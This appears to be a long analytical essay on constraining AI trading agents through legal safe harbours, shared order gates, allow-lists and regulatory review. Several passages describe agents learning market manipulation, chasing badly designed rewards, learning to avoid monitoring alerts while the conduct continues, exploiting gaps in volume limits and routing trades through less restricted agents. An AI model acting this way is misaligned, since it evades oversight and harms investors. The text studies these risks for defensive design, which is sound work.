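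This is similar to Rule 10b-18's volume condition, but the model omits the rule's other three conditions. It makes one decision a day, so it cannot test a ban on trading near the close, and it has no price ceiling or choice of broker. The bank's purchases also don't affect the price in Corti and colleagues' simulations, so the networks couldn't learn to manipulate it, even though a higher average price would increase what the company pays the bank for each share.

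A proper test would need a market that reacts to the agent's orders, a trading day with an open and a close, and a gate that distinguishes the agent's own bids from independent ones. TradeGauntlet already has a reactive market, and adding the other two would probably not be very difficult. Running the models would also be cheap, since its 1,680 sessions cost $18.60 in total.

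## What the permissions share and what a program can check

Anyone testing an agent inside a real safe harbour would first have to turn the legal conditions into code, and some conditions are much easier to code than others. The table compares the three permissions, using the French version of the liquidity contract because hundreds of companies rely on it.

| | Buyback | Stabilisation | French liquidity contract |
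|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The company; in the US, also its affiliates | The underwriters | One broker, acting independently of the company |
| Purpose | EU: one of three listed purposes. US: no list | To support the price after an offering | To improve liquidity and prevent price jumps that the market trend doesn't justify |
| Price | At most the higher of the highest independent bid and the last independent trade | At most the offering price, except for US short covering | Passive orders only, outside auctions |
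| Volume | 25% of average daily volume | No daily limit; the EU limits the over-allotment | 5%, 20% or 30% of average daily volume, once trading exceeds €25,000 a day |
| Timing | US: not at the open or just before the close. EU: not in auctions and, with exceptions, not in closed periods | EU: usually 30 days. US: no fixed period | Not during stabilisation or a takeover bid |
| Disclosure | EU: the plan in advance, then trades within seven sessions. US: monthly totals | Possible support in advance; in the EU, also trades within seven sessions | The contract in advance, then daily totals every six months |
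| Effect of a breach | The company loses its protection | US: the trade is illegal. EU: the underwriters lose their protection | The broker loses its protection |
| Who can change the rule | US: the SEC. EU: lawmakers, with some details left to the Commission | The same bodies | The AMF, after a non-binding opinion from ESMA |

All three permissions limit the number of brokers or bids. An American company may use only one broker a day, a French company may hire only one broker for its liquidity contract, and a US syndicate may have only one stabilising bid at a given price in each market. This makes trades under one permission easy to add up. But most of the limits cover only trades under the same permission, so a company that uses two at once can trade more than either rule was meant to allow.

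### Five kinds of condition

The conditions a gate can enforce depend on where it gets the facts. The table gives an example of each kind of condition from each permission.

| What the gate must know | Buyback | Stabilisation | Liquidity contract | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order itself | It is for the company's own common stock | Its price is no higher than the offering price | It carries the flag that marks contract orders | Yes |
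| Current market data | Its price is no higher than the independent bid or last independent trade | A new US bid is no higher than the last independent trade | A buy order is below the lowest ask, so it is passive | Yes, but the market may move before the order trades |
| The agent's own history | The company has used no other broker today | The US bid has stood without interruption | The account still has enough cash or shares | Yes |
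| Other parties' data or conduct | Affiliates' purchases leave room under the 25% limit | No other syndicate member is bidding at the same price | No takeover bid is being prepared | Only if somebody supplies the facts |
| The purpose | The purchase is not part of a scheme to evade the law | The aim is to prevent or slow a fall in the price | The trader has a legitimate reason | No |

Many conditions belong to several kinds at once. The arithmetic for the American volume limit is simple, but the gate needs average volume from market data, the day's purchases from its own records, and the purchases of any affiliates. The SEC applies one limit to the company and its affiliates together and requires them all to use the same broker. If a subsidiary buys 30,000 shares and doesn't report them until the next morning, the parent's gate may have approved 30,000 shares too many.

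The engineer could avoid this by dividing the allowance in advance. If the subsidiary may buy up to 5% of average volume and the parent up to 20%, each gate needs only its own records, but neither company can use any allowance the other leaves unused.

The same condition can also be easier to check for one stock than for another. If a stock has no published quotes or trade prices, Rule 10b-18 sets the price ceiling at the highest bid from three independent dealers. The company then has to ask the dealers for bids, and its gate has to rely on their answers.

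Rule 104, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, forbids stabilising at a price that the underwriter "knows or has reason to know" results from manipulation. A banker who has read a suspicious email has reason to know. For an agent, "reason to know" might cover everything in the bank's files or only what the bank put in the agent's prompt. No gate can settle which reading is right, so the bank's compliance staff need a way to stop the agent when they have information that the agent lacks.

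### Two permissions in one share

The AMF's decision makes it difficult for a French company to use one AI agent both to run its buyback and to perform its liquidity contract. The broker must trade without instructions, information or influence from the company, and the employee who carries out the contract may not execute any other order in the company's shares. The rule was written for people, but an agent with access to the buyback's plans could favour them as an employee could. It would be safer to use two agents that share no information and to pass both agents' orders through one gate.

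The two permissions also conflict over selling. A liquidity contract involves both buying and selling the company's shares, while the EU exemption generally forbids a company to sell its own shares during a buyback. The European Commission's regulation lifts this ban if the company has published the dates and volumes in advance, or if an independent bank decides when to buy. Otherwise, the buyback could lose its exemption at the first sale under the liquidity contract. Somebody should check whether either condition is met before either agent starts trading.

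Suppose the share counts as liquid, costs €20, and trades an average of 100,000 shares a day on Euronext Paris. The buyback agent may buy 25,000 shares. Leaving aside the flat €25,000, the contract agent may buy another 20,000. If both buy the maximum, each stays within its own limit, but together they spend the company's money on shares equal to 45% of average daily volume.

The total can be higher in a small share. In the earlier example of an illiquid share with a turnover of €40,000 a day, the buyback may add €10,000 to the contract's purchases. This brings the total to €35,000 under the cautious reading of the French limit. Under ESMA's reading the total is €47,000, which is more than the share's average daily turnover.

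Old data can make this worse, because EU rules let a company fix the buyback's average volume when the programme starts. If trading in the liquid share later fell to 60,000 shares a day, the buyback limit would remain 25,000 while the contract's limit fell to 12,000. The combined limit would be 37,000 shares a day, or 62% of current volume.

No court has decided which trades count towards the buyback's 25%, according to AMF guidance quoted in AMAFI's *Intervention des émetteurs cotés sur leurs propres titres et mesures de stabilisation* (2023). The regulator recommends that companies count all trading in their own shares on the venue, including trades under a liquidity contract. They may also suspend the contract during the buyback. The AMF includes the guide in its *Liste de la doctrine par livre*, but it may have revised the recommendation since 2023.

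Under this recommendation, the two agents could buy 25,000 shares between them. If the contract agent had bought 8,000 by noon, the buyback agent could buy up to 17,000. The recommendation covers "all" trading, so a literal reading would also count sales. If the contract agent had also sold 6,000 shares, that reading would leave 11,000 for the buyback agent.

AMAFI, the industry association, asked the AMF to drop the recommendation. It argued that a broker cannot act independently if the company's purchases determine how much the broker may trade. It said that once the buyback had used up the allowance, the broker would in effect have to suspend the contract. AMAFI expected this to reduce trading and increase volatility in smaller companies' shares, which would also make the buyback harder to carry out. It gave no figures for these effects.

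The objection about independence is reasonable, because the contract agent could infer something about the buyback even from a message that 3,000 shares remain. If the company instead gave a fixed 20,000 shares a day to the buyback and 5,000 to the contract, neither agent would learn what the other had done. According to the AMF, contracts account for about 1.3% of trading in liquid shares over a long period, so an allowance of 5% would probably be enough on most days. It might run out on the unusual days when investors most need the broker.

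### Rules for the shared gate

The two permissions interact through price as well as volume. Suppose the last independent trade was at €20.00, the highest independent bid is €19.95 and the lowest ask is €20.20. The French rules let the contract agent bid €20.15, because that order is passive. The buyback agent's ceiling is €20.00, but that depends on which bids count as "independent", a term the Commission's regulation doesn't define. A programmer might treat the €20.15 bid as independent, since the broker has to act independently of the company. The buyback agent could then pay €20.15, even though the only bid at that price was made with the company's own money.

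The agents could also trade with each other. If the contract agent offers shares at €20.00 and the buyback agent bids €20.00, the company buys its own shares from itself. The two orders come from different accounts, so checking each account separately would miss the trade.

A shared gate for the buyback and the liquidity contract could use these rules:

1. Refuse a buy order unless B + L + W + q ≤ 0.25 × A. Here B and L are the shares already bought today under the buyback and the contract, W is the number in buy orders still waiting under either permission, q is the size of the new order, and A is the lower of the two average volumes. With a fixed division, apply the same test to each agent's part.
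2. Apply each permission's own conditions as well.
3. Ignore both agents' bids and trades when working out independent prices.
4. Refuse any order that could trade against the other agent's.
5. Stop the contract during stabilisation or a takeover bid.

The fifth rule excludes trades instead of adding them up, because stabilisation has no daily volume limit and so there is no shared allowance to divide. The two permissions also conflict, since an underwriter may support a falling price while a broker must not work against the market's underlying trend. The French rules suspend the liquidity contract from the first day of trading in the stabilised shares until the final report on the stabilisation appears, which may be up to a week after the stabilisation period ends. A gate should wait for that report, because restarting the contract automatically on day 31 could be several days early.

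Investors would have trouble spotting a mistake in any of this. The company publishes its buyback trades within seven sessions, but has until a month after each half-year ends to publish the liquidity contract's daily totals. An investor who wanted to add up the purchases made on January 2 might have to wait until the end of July.

### Why a general ban remains

A designer can add a rule for each interaction between permissions that somebody notices. The general ban on manipulation covers the interactions nobody has noticed, and it still applies to trades within the limits. The AMF says it would prosecute manipulation under a liquidity contract however small the contract's share of trading.

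One reason to keep the ban is that most conditions apply to one order or one day, while manipulation can be spread over weeks. Suppose that under an honest liquidity contract, daily net purchases average zero, with a standard deviation of 5,000 shares. A day with net purchases of 6,000 is ordinary. But if an agent buys a net 6,000 shares on each of 20 days, it accumulates 120,000. If the days are independent, the standard deviation over 20 days is 5,000 × √20, or about 22,400 shares, so the total is more than five standard deviations above zero.

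Even this doesn't prove manipulation. An honest broker may buy for weeks in a falling market because investors keep selling, so its trading days are not independent. Somebody has to find out what else was happening, such as whether the company was about to pay for an acquisition in shares.

Under Regulation M, the SEC can act without proving a trader's purpose. A rule this strict is easier to justify around a share offering, when the people selling the shares have an obvious reason to support the price. A similar ban on ordinary trading would stop a lot of honest business.

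The general ban also makes people cautious. A broker who isn't sure where manipulation begins may avoid borderline trades because the penalty could end their career. An agent doesn't face that penalty, and if its training reward depends only on profit and the gate's refusals, it has no reason to avoid a harmful pattern that the gate permits.

A firm that wants to automate the ban therefore needs to review the whole pattern of trades afterwards. The review should cover all accounts and permissions together, and compare the trades with dates that matter to the company, such as those of results, share issues and loan tests. The review needs a record of cancelled and refused orders as well as completed trades, with each order flagged to show which permission the agent was using.

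The review also has to look for something other than breaches of the gate's limits, because a test that only repeated the gate's calculations would find nothing, as in TradeGauntlet. The AMF's internal model searches for order patterns that lead to significant price movements, whether or not each order was within the limits. A firm could do the same by checking whether the price tends to rise while its agents buy and fall back when they stop.

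When a pattern looks suspicious, investigators can examine the agent's instructions and training reward, much as they would read a trader's emails. Finding that the company's finance director had rewarded the agent for a higher closing price would be strong evidence of purpose. Investigators need the authority to suspend the agent while they investigate. They should also keep some tests out of its training, since an agent that loses reward for each alert may learn to avoid triggering alerts without stopping the conduct.

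### Trading at the limit

An agent gains from reaching a fixed limit only if the limit keeps it from a higher reward, so the common worry that an agent will use every limit to the full is too strong. Suppose an agent gains g for each share it buys, and the cost of trading is c·q², where q is the quantity. Its reward is g·q − c·q², which is highest when q = g/(2c). If c is €0.000002 and g is 10 cents, the reward is highest at 25,000 shares, so the agent will stop at a limit of 20,000. If g is 4 cents, the reward is highest at 10,000 shares and the limit makes no difference.

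A buyback agent rewarded for paying low prices has little reason to bid at the price ceiling all day, but one rewarded for a high share price does have a reason, and it will probably use the full volume limit too. The firm should record how often each agent reaches each limit, because an agent that always bids at the price ceiling may have the wrong reward.

Defenders of fixed limits can reply that this is what the limits are for. If regulators chose 25% because purchases of that size are acceptable, an agent that buys 25% every day does no more harm than they allowed for. This is a good argument about the number of shares, since the cap applies whatever the agent intends.

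Most of the evidence comes from people who stayed far below the limits. In France, the AMF puts the long-run market share of liquidity contracts at 2% in illiquid shares, 1.3% in liquid ones and 0.5% in highly liquid ones, against daily limits of 30%, 20% and 5%. These figures include quiet days and are measured slightly differently from the limits. Even so, an agent that used its full allowance every day would trade roughly ten to fifteen times as much as the average contract. Companies also committed less money than they could have. ESMA noted that 90% of contracts in illiquid shares had less than €1 million, half the €2 million maximum in the AMF's 2021 rules. The AMF's favourable findings on spreads may therefore not apply to an agent that uses its full allowance.

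The reply also depends on the limits working together. Rule 10b-18 doesn't require a company to spread its purchases over the day. In the earlier example, a company could save its whole allowance of 200,000 shares for the ten minutes before 3:50 p.m. If 5% of the day's 800,000 shares normally trade in that time, the company would be trying to buy five times the usual volume. The price ceiling would stop it from bidding the price up, and it might not find enough sellers. But its bid could still keep the price from falling just before the close.

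An agent could also exploit what the limits leave out. The French volume limits count completed trades, so a large order that never trades uses none of the allowance. ESMA warned that even passive orders can influence the price indirectly when volumes are high, because they change the balance of the order book and the gap between bid and ask. The shared gate described above would limit this for buy orders, because it counts those still waiting, but it would need a similar limit for sell orders.

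The legal limit is therefore a poor starting point for an agent's own limit. A firm could start near the volumes that human brokers trade and test higher limits in a simulated market. The test could use a simple script that trades the full allowance at the worst permitted time every day. If the script can hold the price up, the limit is too loose, even if the firm's current agent never trades near it.

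## What is lost when only listed trades are allowed

A trading firm that limited its agents to today's safe harbours and accepted practices could buy back shares for companies, support new issues and run liquidity contracts, but do almost nothing else. Each of these permissions covers one fairly slow task in one company's securities, and only the liquidity contract is designed for both buying and selling.

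### Trades with no list

Arbitrage is one kind of trade that is lost. If a share is on offer at €20.00 on one exchange while somebody bids €20.03 on another, an arbitrageur can buy on the first and sell on the second. This earns three cents a share before costs and helps to bring the two prices together. The EU buyback exemption doesn't cover the sale, and the French liquidity contract covers neither order because both would trade immediately.

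Hedging is worse suited to these lists, because refusing a hedge can leave a bank with more risk. Suppose a bank has sold customers options to buy a million shares from it at a fixed price. At a share price of $40 it needs to hold 500,000 shares to offset its risk, and at $42 it needs 600,000. When the price rises, the bank has to buy 100,000 shares quickly, at whatever sellers are asking. Under a buyback agent's price ceiling, the bank would often have to wait until somebody else had paid more. If the price climbed another $2 while it waited, the missing shares would cost the bank $200,000. A hedging list would also be hard to write. In the Credit Suisse case, investors alleged that the bank had used its hedging to destroy the value of its notes, but the only activity visible at a gate would have been a bank buying futures to cover a real exposure.

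Market making looks closest to the liquidity contract, but a market maker may quote prices in hundreds of shares, cancels most of its orders as prices move, and sometimes has to trade aggressively to get rid of a position. EU law requires market makers to have systems that let them fulfil their agreements with exchanges, but this requirement doesn't specify which orders are safe. A national regulator could try to accept a market-making practice under Article 13, but the procedure can take years, and regulators have so far accepted only liquidity contracts this way.

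The missing lists don't show that these activities are more dangerous than a buyback, since most traders never needed a safe harbour.

### When a list is worth its cost

Whether to refuse unlisted trades depends on three amounts, each measured over a year:

- V, the value of the lawful trades that the gate would refuse
- H, the expected harm from the abusive trades that it would prevent
- R, the cost of having people review unlisted trades instead

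Refusing every unlisted trade costs V, and permitting them all costs H. If reviewers catch a fraction d of the abuse and approve every lawful trade in time, reviewing the trades costs R + (1 − d)·H. The firm should choose the cheapest of the three options. The table uses invented figures for two agents, with d = 90%.

| | Buyback agent | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted orders per year | 250 | 25 million |
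| Average value of each order | $200 | 20 cents |
| Yearly chance of a manipulation episode | 2% | 2% |
| Harm from one episode | $10 million | $50 million |
| Cost of reviewing one order | $100 | $1 |
| **Refuse all unlisted orders** | $50,000 | $5 million |
| **Permit them all** | $200,000 | $1 million |
| **Review them all** | $45,000 | $25.1 million |

For the buyback agent, reviewing orders is slightly cheaper than refusing them, and both are much cheaper than permitting everything. Refusal would be cheaper than review if a review cost more than $120. The refused orders are worth little because the company can usually buy the same shares a little later. Permitting everything would be cheapest only if the yearly chance of an episode fell below about 0.3%.

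For the market maker, permitting everything is cheapest, and refusal would be cheaper only if the chance of an episode rose above 10%. A chance that high might be realistic for an agent that finds its own strategies. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent learned a pump-and-dump unprompted, but only in unusually calm markets. Nobody has a good estimate of the chance in a real market.

A better list can also change the answer. Suppose a list made for market makers lost only 15% of the value of these orders, the same proportion as the fills Sonnet lost behind TradeGauntlet's gate. V would fall to $750,000, and the list would be cheaper than permitting everything. That assumes the list prevents all the abuse. If it prevented only half, the firm would lose $750,000 in trades and still face $500,000 in expected harm, so permitting everything would again be cheaper.

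The firm's calculation will differ from society's. Suppose $10 million of the $50 million harm falls on the firm, as fines and legal costs, and the rest falls on other investors. Even if the list prevented all abuse, the firm would gain from adopting it only if the chance of an episode exceeded 7.5%, compared with 1.5% if we count everybody's losses. The threshold for society is probably lower still, because rivals will pick up some of the trades the firm loses.

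A gate also catches mistakes, which the model leaves out. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told traders in his speech *Renaissance at market speed* (2026) that the FCA had fined a Citigroup entity £27.7 million for weak controls that let a trader sell $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. A simple limit on order value could have stopped that sale without anyone deciding whether it was manipulation.

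### Losing trades to rivals

A firm that adopts an allow-list when its competitors don't will lose some trades to them. How much this matters depends on how many unrestricted agents it faces. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026), human traders said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in believing this, but if they are right, firms have some time to test restricted agents before competition forces them to loosen the limits.

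Small investors' agents are already trading. In a June letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress wrote that retail brokerage platforms had begun letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Some platforms disclosed that they did not supervise, monitor or audit these agents.

If regulators imposed one list on everyone, no firm would lose trades to a freer rival, but the whole market might become less liquid. *The Potential Effects of Reg AT*, a Mercatus Center opinion piece, made a similar argument against detailed rules for algorithmic trading proposed by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It predicted that the rules would make it harder for legitimate traders to supply liquidity and keep spreads narrow. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020, so nobody could test the prediction.

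A common list could do the most damage in a crisis. If every market maker had the same daily volume cap, heavy selling could exhaust all the caps within an hour and leave few buyers. Foster and Sherman worry that AI agents will respond alike because they learned from similar data. Identical limits could also make agents stop trading at the same time, even if their strategies differed. Regulators could reduce this risk by relaxing the caps after a market-wide halt, as the SEC did for buybacks.

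Known limits may also make an agent easier to exploit. In the earlier buyback example, the company's price ceiling was $40.10. Suppose the lowest ask is $40.20 and the agent always bids the ceiling price. Another trader buys 100 shares at $40.20, which raises the ceiling to $40.20, and then sells the agent 20,000 shares at that price. The trader receives $2,000 more than at $40.10. This is probably manipulation by the other trader, but the agent's predictable bidding makes it profitable. The company could have the agent bid below the ceiling and vary the timing and size of its orders. It can keep these tighter limits secret even though the legal limits are public.

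No one appears to have measured any of these three drawbacks directly. The closest evidence on visibility is that American underwriters avoid the public stabilising bid, but its price limits may deter them as much as the publicity does.

### Whether limits help an agent learn

An allow-list can help a learning agent if it rules out bad choices. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues tested this on three business problems in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025). An action mask sets the probability of each disallowed action to zero, so the agent spends no training time on it. Some of their masks excluded impossible actions, while others steered the agent towards choices people already believed were good.

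In a car factory's paint shop, the agent had to rearrange incoming cars to keep paint colour changes to a minimum. With the largest storage area, an agent trained with all the masks needed about half as many colour changes as one trained with none. It also learned faster. In one medium-sized version, the agent without masks took 500,000 steps to earn a positive reward, while an agent with only impossible actions masked earned positive rewards from the first practice round.

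The second problem resembles a trading allowance. A company may switch off its air conditioning for only three 15-minute periods a day and must use them to keep its electricity demand below a limit. The agent sees a forecast of demand, which may be wrong, and learns only at the end of the day whether it succeeded. The mask lets the agent switch off the air conditioning only when forecast demand is above a threshold. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded.

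| Forecast error (standard deviation) | No mask, or threshold up to 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

The strictest mask worked best because it made the agent save its three chances for the peaks, which the agent never learned to do by itself. A buyback agent could have the same difficulty with its one exceptional block purchase a week. A rule that reserved the exception for unusually large sellers might help.

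The third problem was managing stock, where the masks limited orders according to a standard rule of thumb. The masks lowered costs when running out of stock was expensive. When running out was cheap, the rule worked poorly and the agent did better without it. In this case, with random delivery times, the two masks raised costs by about 9% and 16%.

So a mask helps when it contains good advice about the task. Legal conditions were not written as trading advice, although a price ceiling happens to stop a buyback agent from overpaying. A limit on cancellations gives a market-making agent little useful advice and could keep it from learning to update its quotes. None of the three problems involved other traders who could react to the agent. In the electricity problem, the researchers appear to have trained only one agent for each setting, so some of the differences there may be due to chance.

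### What scholars and regulators want

Legal scholars have mostly debated who is liable when an algorithm misbehaves. Yadav (2016) warned that the liability rules in securities regulation look increasingly fragile as trading becomes automated. Lin, whose argument appears in The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, adds that the law targets people with bad intentions, while an opaque algorithm can act without a guilty state of mind. An allow-list would avoid this difficulty.

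Whoever writes an allow-list has to know enough to set its limits. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025) argues that any legal reform would benefit from detailed knowledge of how sophisticated algorithms behave. His team trained learning agents in a simulated market because market data and theory leave much of this behaviour hidden. The same approach could test a proposed list before anyone adopts it.

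Financial regulators have asked for controls on AI agents, but they have not proposed an allow-list or required firms to get regulatory approval for each algorithm. The most detailed guidance is ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not itself binding but explains binding rules. Trading firms must have "hard blocks" that stop orders beyond set limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages. Traders may not override these blocks or get round them by splitting an order. Changing a limit requires a review involving risk and compliance staff. Market makers' quotes also need controls.

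These blocks are a deny-list, since any order inside the limits can go through. They mainly guard against mistakes and disorderly trading, so a small spoof would pass. ESMA expects firms to test an algorithm before using it and after any material change, and suggests retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody tested. The firm authorises the algorithm, and supervisors check the firm's records. AI trading does not currently count as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, although that classification is reviewed every year.

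The FCA also leaves firms to choose their controls. Rathi told traders in February 2026 that "at market speed, you can't have a human approving every decision". He wanted controls that fit each use, with guardrails set beforehand and monitoring during trading. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) said in June that some areas would still need detailed rules but that traditional rule-making would no longer work in others, without saying which applied to trading.

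American regulators put more weight on what firms' tools do than on how they work. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they use, but that the SEC will not dictate which models they choose. He rejected the idea that AI needs entirely new rules. CFTC chairman Michael Selig promised a "grounded" approach to AI agents at an October forum and asked the industry for suggestions, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. The forum's agenda included whether and how existing rules apply to agents' trades, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

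FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokers, comes closer to the idea of a gate. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), it warns that agents may exceed their authority or pursue badly designed rewards. It suggests that firms consider where people should oversee an agent and how to restrict its actions, but lets firms choose the restrictions. Foster and Sherman are more specific in their letter. They ask whether the SEC has required or recommended position limits, order-size limits or approval of trades, and whether any brokerage or AI developer received formal approval or legal relief before launching agentic trading.

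### Limits in return for legal certainty

Regulators might not need to impose a list if they offered a safe harbour to firms that followed it. Many companies already treat the voluntary limits in Rule 10b-18, the safe harbour for buybacks, as binding. In the invented example, refusing unlisted orders costs the buyback company $50,000 a year. Even if the company bore only half of the $200,000 in expected harm, it would gain by accepting the limits.

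The market maker would turn down the same offer. Its share of the expected harm is only $200,000 a year, so even complete legal protection is worth less than the $750,000 it would lose under a list made for market makers. Real firms have also turned down safe harbours that didn't suit them, such as the Italian and Portuguese liquidity contracts, which hardly any companies use.

A voluntary safe harbour would also appeal most to firms with the riskiest agents. The market maker would accept if it privately believed its agent had a 10% chance of manipulating the market, because its expected cost would then be $1 million. Regulators might welcome this, since those agents most need limits. But if the limits failed to stop the manipulation, the safe harbour would protect the firms most likely to cause it.

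Protection can also make a firm less careful. Before joining the safe harbour, the market maker in the example bears a fifth of the harm, so it has some reason to look for abuse that its gate misses. If joining removes all the firm's liability for listed trades, the firm loses that reason, while investors still bear their losses. Learning agents make this problem more serious because they may search the permitted trades for a profitable form of manipulation that the rule's drafters overlooked.

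Existing safe harbours reduce the problem by protecting very little, but that gives firms less reason to accept limits. As a compromise, the regulator could spare a compliant firm from fines but still stop its agent and take back the profits. The firm would then gain nothing from abusive trades that are on the list, and an honest mistake would not ruin it.

Giving up unlisted trades in return for a safe harbour is probably worth more to firms in the EU, which has an effects test, than to firms in the US. Lin's argument suggests that US regulators will find it harder to prove purpose when an agent chose the strategy, and a firm that already expects to escape liability has less use for a safe harbour.

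### Approval, trials and partial lists

People can review unlisted trades effectively only if there are few of them. The buyback agent in the example sends one unlisted order a day, so a compliance officer could consider each one properly. The market maker sends 100,000. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 833 hours a day, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts, and most of the prices would be out of date before anyone replied.

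People could instead approve a strategy, and the gate could refuse orders from any version they hadn't approved. This would work better for an agent that stays the same between reviews than for one that keeps learning. Reviewers may also start approving everything if nearly every request is harmless. When a trader may override a warning, ESMA recommends requiring an active step, such as re-entering the order's details. An AI agent could do that instantly, so the step would have to be one only a person can take.

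A trial permission lets an agent do something new on a small scale until a fixed date. The SEC planned a similar "innovation exemption" for trading tokenised securities (securities recorded on a blockchain). freewritings.law's *SEC Leadership Signals Major Digital Assets Developments at ETHDenver* says traders would get temporary relief from some rules in return for approved lists of buyers and sellers and limits on volume. Katten's *SEC Chairman Atkins Outlines Vision and Priorities at SIFMA Compliance and Legal* adds that the plan would include an "off-ramp" for products that don't meet the SEC's standards. The FCA already helps firms test AI in live markets, but Rathi said wholesale trading firms use its testing schemes less than other firms do.

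A short trial gives little evidence about rare harm. If an agent trades for 60 days without an incident, and the days are independent, the chance of an incident could still be as high as 5% a day at the 95% confidence level, or about 12 incidents a year. Ruling out more than one a year at the same confidence level would take about 750 trading days, or three years, without an incident. So a firm should keep the limits small during the trial and use a simulator to look for ways the permission could be abused. When the trial ends, the agent still needs permission to close the positions it has built up.

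The remaining option is to use strict lists for some tasks and ordinary controls for others. Buybacks, stabilisation and liquidity contracts suit strict lists because regulators have already written most of the conditions and the agent can usually wait. Market making, hedging and arbitrage would keep hard blocks and monitoring until somebody writes and tests a list that doesn't block too much honest trading. Trial permissions could supply some of the evidence needed for such a list. This division is the easiest to justify with what is known now, but the agents that have the most freedom would remain under the weaker controls.

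A strict allow-list also creates an incentive to move trades to less restricted agents. If a bank's buyback agent reaches its daily limit, the bank's hedging agent could buy the same shares and pass them to the company later. The strict list should therefore apply to every purchase made for the company, whichever agent sends the order.
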